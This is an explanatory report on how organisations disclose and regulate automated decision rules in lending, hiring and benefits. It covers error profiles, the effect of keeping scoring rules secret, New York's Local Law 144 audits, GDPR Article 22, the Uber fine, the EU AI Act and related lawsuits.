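Outsiders need a way to tell which deployers to question. Cofone and Strandburg propose that deployers first publish an *error profile*, which gives the rates of false positives and false negatives overall and for each important group. As in the bank example, a positive decision is one that benefits the decision subject. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay.

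| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants approved | 80 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants refused | 20 | 80 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 10% | 10% |

The rule is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes mostly benefit people in group A and harm people in group B. Cofone and Strandburg describe a similar pattern in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it was more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend.

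The deployer's next step depends on the profile. If both error rates are low in every group, Cofone and Strandburg see little reason to suspect the deployer and little room for gaming, so they would usually have the deployer publish the rule unless it contained a genuine trade secret. Some accurate rules can still be gamed, however. Visits to a gang's hideout may identify its members almost perfectly until the gang learns that the police are watching and meets somewhere else.

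One argument for publishing a rule that often accepts unqualified applicants and often rejects qualified ones is that gaming can do little further harm. This is partly right. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and publication lets everyone pass. The rule will then be right 50% of the time. A rule that was right 60% of the time before publication loses 10 percentage points of accuracy, while one that was right 90% of the time loses 40.

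Rules of middling quality are the hardest to judge. If the errors are mainly of one kind or fall mainly on one group, Cofone and Strandburg would require the deployer to justify the imbalance, and to disclose more if it cannot. They also suggest checking whether the deployer's worry about gaming is consistent with the errors it accepts. Gaming produces false positives, so the worry is less credible if the deployer already tolerates many of them.

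The proposal has several weaknesses. A lender can only estimate its false negatives. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely, and would treat a deployer's failure to produce any profile as a warning sign. An unequal profile is also weak evidence of neglect, since the groups may differ in how many people qualify, as they did in Amsterdam. Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they say it is reasonable to conclude from equal profiles that a rule is unbiased. The hospital algorithm, for example, would have looked fair if its owners had checked its predictions against costs.

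They also say that publishing an error profile creates no risk of gaming. That is reasonable for loans, since the table above would not help anyone get a loan. In tax enforcement, however, the false positives are cheats who pass as honest. If the IRS announced that it missed nine cheats in ten, some honest taxpayers might be tempted to cheat.

### Telling different people different things

A deployer can tell the public what its rule predicts, where the data come from and how often it is wrong, but show the code and exact weights only to people who will keep them confidential. Cofone and Strandburg suggest independent auditors, expert government agencies, and the lawyers and experts in a court case. Unions or public interest groups could also see them in confidence on behalf of decision subjects. The deployer can also disclose in stages, revealing more if the first stage raises doubts.

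These intermediaries may have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the deployer may be reluctant to find fault, and a government agency is better placed to oversee a private lender than to oversee another part of the government. Intermediaries also need to understand statistics and the field where the deployer uses the rule.

### When applicants have to guess

The usual model of strategic classification assumes that applicants know the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when applicants do not. In their model, each applicant to a bank sees some past cases and the decisions on them, estimates the rule from these, and alters their data to satisfy the estimate. The bank uses a rule designed for applicants who know it, and hopes that the estimates will be close enough.

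Let *f* be the bank's rule and *g* the applicants' estimate of it. The *price of opacity* is

err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The first term is the bank's error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

The earlier bank example has one applicant at each score. Those at 600 or above qualify, and everyone will raise their score by up to 50 points. The table of the bank's mistakes shows that a small error in the applicants' estimate can do great damage.

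| Real threshold | Published | Hidden, applicants guess 10 points too low | Hidden, applicants guess 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 unqualified approved | None | 40 unqualified approved |
| 650 | None | 50 qualified refused | 10 qualified refused |

Suppose that the real threshold is 650 and everyone believes it is 640. Qualified applicants below 640 climb to exactly 640 and stop, and those from 640 to 649 think that they have already passed. The bank refuses all 50. The guess was wrong about only ten of the possible scores, but many people had moved to one of those ten. (Applicants who aimed a little above their estimate, to be safe, would avoid some of this.)

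With a threshold of 600, secrecy helps the bank because unqualified applicants misjudge how much they need to raise their scores. Secrecy therefore protects a bank that has not adjusted its threshold for gaming, but harms one that has already raised it.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes under secrecy goes from approval to refusal. Some of these people did not deserve approval. Refusing them corrects mistakes the published rule would have made, so they cannot outnumber those mistakes. If the total number of people affected is more than twice the number of mistakes, secrecy must make the rule less accurate.

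The researchers also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. When applicants had seen few past cases, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. It still reduced it by about four points when each applicant had seen 4,096 cases. When applicants had few cases to learn from, about half of the qualified ones whom the published rule would have approved were refused.

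People with few useful contacts suffered most. One simulated applicant would have been approved with her true data, but nearly everyone she knew on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her data and lost the loan. The size of these effects among real borrowers is uncertain, because the researchers simulated people's responses and judged the rule against Prosper's own risk scores, not actual repayment.

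The experiment in Nairobi appears to contradict this result, because the rule that anticipated gaming made smaller errors when it was hidden than when it was disclosed. The results probably differ because the two rules allow for gaming in different ways. The Nairobi rule gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change, and it worked well even if nobody responded. A raised threshold works only if qualified applicants know how much they need to raise their scores.

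Disclosing a rule may even improve its predictions. Cofone and Strandburg cite this finding from *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) and say it can hold even when gaming takes little effort. For example, disclosure could prompt able people to finish a demanding course that others find harder. Finishing the course would then separate the two groups better than it did when few people knew that it counted.

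A hidden rule may also be discovered. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. A bank that relies on secrecy to protect a threshold of 600 could lose that protection if such a campaign succeeded.

### What gamers and overseers can use

The information that is most useful for gaming a rule is often different from what an overseer needs first.

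| Information | Use to a gamer | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule predicts | Little | Reveals a poor proxy, such as cost in place of illness |
| Sources of the data | Little, if someone verifies the data | Reveals missing or unreliable records |
| Error profile | Little, except in enforcement | Shows who bears the mistakes |
| List of inputs | Some | Reveals irrelevant or unlawful inputs |
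| Weights and thresholds | A great deal | Allows an exact check of the calculation |
| Where and when checks take place | A great deal | Reveals gaps in enforcement |

Participants in Nairobi who knew only what the app was designed to guess were much less successful at changing their behaviour in the rewarded direction than those who saw the formula. In the hospital case, a patient who knew that the algorithm predicted costs could have benefited only by running up medical bills, but any doctor could have objected to using costs as a proxy.

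A common compromise is to list the inputs without their weights, as Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus already do. Applicants must still guess how much each input counts, which is the situation Ghalme and colleagues studied. Showing the weights and thresholds to an auditor in confidence also leaves applicants guessing. If a bank has raised its threshold to 650, a qualified applicant with a score of 620 needs to know the new threshold as well.

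## Laws and oversight, and what they have achieved

A law can compel a deployer to give a rule's weights to an auditor who promises to keep them confidential. Legislators have also required deployers to involve a person in important decisions, assess a rule before using it and answer for any discrimination it causes. Each duty addresses a different kind of failure. Each law has to define which rules it covers, and deployers can adapt to avoid being covered, much as loan applicants adapt to improve their scores.

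### An annual audit for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses such a tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial products.

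The auditor calculates a *selection rate*, the share of each sex and racial group that the tool lets through, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group to get an *impact ratio*. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

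The audit can show at most that a rule treats these groups unequally. It would not detect a tool that picked the wrong people from every group at the same rate, as a search for the word "officer" might.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

The city's rules define a covered tool by its technique and by how the employer uses its output. The technique qualifies only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and how much they count. A filter that a recruiter wrote by hand, such as "reject anyone without a degree", is therefore exempt, even if it automatically rejects thousands of people.

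On use, the tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rules recognise only three ways of doing this:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer combines the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

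An employer can avoid the second test by giving two criteria equal weight. Suppose a candidate's final mark is the average of the tool's score and a recruiter's rating. If recruiters give almost everyone a similar rating, the tool's scores still largely determine how candidates rank. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ratings have one of 5, and the two are uncorrelated, the scores account for 20²/(20² + 5²), or 94%, of the variance in the final marks.

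Each employer judges whether its own tool is covered, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law offers no formal way to challenge that judgement. Two employers can use the same model while only one is subject to the law. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The researchers did not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. They used the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not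 those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a low ratio gives a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations costs at most $547,500, and a lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that suspects its tool of bias may therefore find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to publish. Nearly all the ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8, which the researchers think may reflect employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

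### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the work.

About 16% of the reports relied on "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too few real cases. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same selection rate on average, whatever the real tool does. Other audits pooled data from several employers that used the same product, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that published the report.

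For tools that give scores, the required calculation can miss disparities in who is selected. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1, meaning that the two groups have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

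Missing data are a bigger problem still, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city's rules contain a specimen audit in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The specimen leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much such people could matter. If *s* is the number selected from a group of *n* known members, and all *x* unknown applicants also belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between

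*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

For the Black applicants in the specimen, that is between 27% and 66%. The ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27.

By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

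They also found that 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because each audit contains many ratios and some are for very small groups. In the city's example audit, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Few of these faults break the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

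### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

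The 17 are only potential violations, because nobody has investigated them fully. But the gap is large, and the comparison covers only companies that had already published audits.

The staff also called the city's hotline with invented complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools and benefits from stricter enforcement.) Even a working hotline would receive few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was used, let alone how much weight it had.

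The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, track complaints and get technical help with its reviews, but it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all of the 17.

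The definition of a covered tool has stayed the same. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) repeats it and requires only a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the exceptions cover contracts, legal obligations and consent. Even when an exception applies, the deployer must provide safeguards, usually including a chance to contest the decision with a person.

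This measure could stop a rule that makes obvious mistakes when nobody is checking its decisions. Unlike Local Law 144, it applies whatever technique is used, so it also covers hand-written formulas.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies can try to avoid it by splitting the work so that none of them makes a fully automated decision. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, argued in court that it only calculated scores and that banks decided on loans. If the court had agreed, the bank could have pointed to the employee who rejected the applicant, and SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lower courts still have to work out how strongly a lender must draw on the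 score for the ruling to apply.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A suitable explanation might describe how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

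Such an explanation would show applicants, qualified or not, how far they fell short of a hidden threshold, so the ruling helps most where the data are hard to falsify.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the software that suspended its drivers, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL.

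Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for possible fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, and drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no person took part in these decisions between 2018 and 2022, and that the software permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* adds that Uber had not properly told drivers that the decisions were automated.

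The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, and Uber called it disproportionate. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claim that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that software alone had never removed a driver permanently. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and temporary suspensions.

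Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Appeals against such fines can take years and often reduce or overturn them. A driver who lost work in 2018 has waited eight years for a decision that still isn't final. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a claim for compensation.

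Because the authority found no human involvement at all, the case does not settle how much would have been enough. In 2023, in a case several drivers brought against Uber, an Amsterdam appeals court found that staff involvement in some dismissals was little more than symbolic, so those decisions still counted as automated.

Other countries give drivers less protection. According to Mills & Reeve, a 2025 British law lets companies rely on their own legitimate interests to justify automated decisions if they inform people and let them obtain a human review. In the United States, a federal court has blocked a municipal law that would prevent Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without notice or an investigation. *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* (Smith, 2026) reports that unions asked an appeals court in September to lift the block.

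### Whether a reviewer catches mistakes

Article 22 relies on a person to notice the computer's mistakes, and the evidence that people do so is mixed. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score did alone.

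A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score for each case. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only the score and a button to confirm it cannot do.

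Review can also add mistakes. Suppose a program suspends 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 50 of them are innocent. A reviewer clears half of the innocent drivers, but also 5% of the guilty ones. The number of innocent drivers suspended falls from 50 to 25, but about 48 guilty drivers return to work, so total mistakes rise from 50 to about 73. The review may still be worthwhile, because wrongly losing an income is worse than wrongly escaping a suspension, but a deployer that measures only accuracy would abolish it.

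Nor does a right to contest decisions do much about gaming, because people who benefit from a loophole will not ask for a review.

### Assessments and registers

An assessment before use could reveal a poor proxy while it is still easy to change. Canada has required one for most new automated decision systems in federal departments since 2020. The department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the resulting score places the system in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

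The definition is broad enough to include simple hand-written rules. But the score is itself a decision rule, and the department it constrains supplies the answers. A second set of questions covers safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these gets 15% off its risk score. For example, a system with a risk score of 55% would stay in the third level, which begins just above 50%, if the department earned 79% of the safeguard points. At 80%, the system would drop to the second level, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

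In Colombia, too, officials supplied the data for a score with a known threshold. There is no sign that Canadian departments cheat, but researchers could check by looking for scores bunched just above 80% or just below 50% in the published assessments.

A public register is a more modest measure that lets people know a rule exists. Chad Markey could have used a complete register to find out which residency programmes used Cortex. New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, but a follow-up audit by the Comptroller found the inventory still incomplete, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

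A spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools. The city council has also ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to evaluate the tools and handle public complaints. By September the city had budgeted six posts for the office but announced nothing further.

### Europe's postponed duties

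The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Companies that supply systems for these uses will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders, will also have to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system.

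None of this has been tested in practice, because the duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported. Supporters of a delay argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Under the Act as passed, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

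The Act has an exemption much like New York's, for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the supplier is the first to judge whether a system qualifies. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and profiling includes evaluating their performance at work or their creditworthiness. A supplier of a résumé-ranking tool would therefore struggle to claim the exemption, however little weight the employer claimed to give the ranking.

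The definition of AI leaves a different gap, because the Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Robodebt calculation, which divided a yearly income into fortnights, would probably not have counted as AI.

### Who can be sued

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from a vendor that controls the model and the data. A lawsuit against the vendor could address a fault in a tool that many employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its products. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

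Workday answered that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had given it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The quick rejection suggests that no person read the application, but a lawful rule, such as requiring a licence, could also have caused it.

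Liability under discrimination law gives vendors a reason to look for bias that audit rules don't cover. But the law would not help an applicant whom a tool rejected for an arbitrary reason unrelated to race, age or another protected trait.

States are adding their own rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect. Employers must also tell employees that they use AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how. A Connecticut law will require notices from October 2027, but not audits. Earlier versions of the bill would have required employers to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but the final text omits this requirement.

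The Illinois law also forbids employers to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. On its own, that ban would be easy to evade, because an employer could use commute length instead and get much the same result. The law's ban on discriminatory effects covers that substitute as well.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Australian government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, some only in principle. The department used to comply with a tribunal's ruling in a single case and carry on as before. To address this, the new tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 has a panel for cases of wider importance, and tribunal members must take the panel's guidance into account in similar cases. A revived advisory council looks for problems that recur across government. The panel still can't hear a case unless somebody appeals, and Robodebt's victims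 often did not know they had grounds to.

From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and companies covered by the privacy law must also state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with the help of computer programs and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The wording is broad enough to cover a simple calculation. But a department could comply by disclosing that it uses tax records to identify overpayments, without mentioning that it averages the figures in those records. In late 2024 the government also consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions by its agencies, which could go further.

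### Too weak, too costly or aimed at the wrong party

Critics who find these duties too weak want stronger rules as well as better enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. They propose that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them in one place, and that audits cover more groups.

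Business critics object to the cost of following different definitions in every state and city. European regulators also face complaints from abroad, including from an American official, quoted by Reuters, who called fines on technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU. Whether the cost is worthwhile is hard to judge because so little is known about the benefit. *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor.

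Another objection is that the law applies to the tool but not to the human decisions it replaces. No law requires employers to publish the bias of their human recruiters. A candidate who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a recruiter would have been less biased, and an employer might abandon a mildly biased tool for a more biased manager. Publishing the same ratios for decisions made without the tool would answer this objection, at some extra expense.

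Both sides could gain if vendors did part of the auditing. If 500 employers rent the same product, one thorough audit of the model costs less than 500 superficial ones, and the vendor has data that the employers lack. Each employer would then report only what it alone knows, such as its threshold and how many people it selected from each group.

### Which rules the definitions catch

The laws differ most in which decision rules they leave out. The table applies four of the laws to two invented hiring tools. One is a keyword filter that a recruiter wrote by hand, which rejects people on its own. The other is a machine-learned score that counts for half of a candidate's mark, alongside a recruiter's rating. The answers are based on a plain reading of the laws' definitions, and a court might disagree.

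| Law | Hand-written filter | Learned score that counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Not covered | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Not covered, unless the recruiter's part is a formality |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Covered | Probably covered |

New York's definition misses both because it requires a particular technique and a dominant weight. An employer can change the technique or the weight without changing whom it rejects. Connecticut's definition covers computer processes whose output is a substantial factor in the decision, which is harder to evade on paper. It is also vaguer, so honest employers will have more trouble knowing whether it applies to them.

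A law that prohibits an effect, as in Illinois, avoids most of these questions. But someone then has to measure the effect, which requires knowing the race, sex or age of the people the rule rejected. Most of the New York audits lacked at least some of that information.
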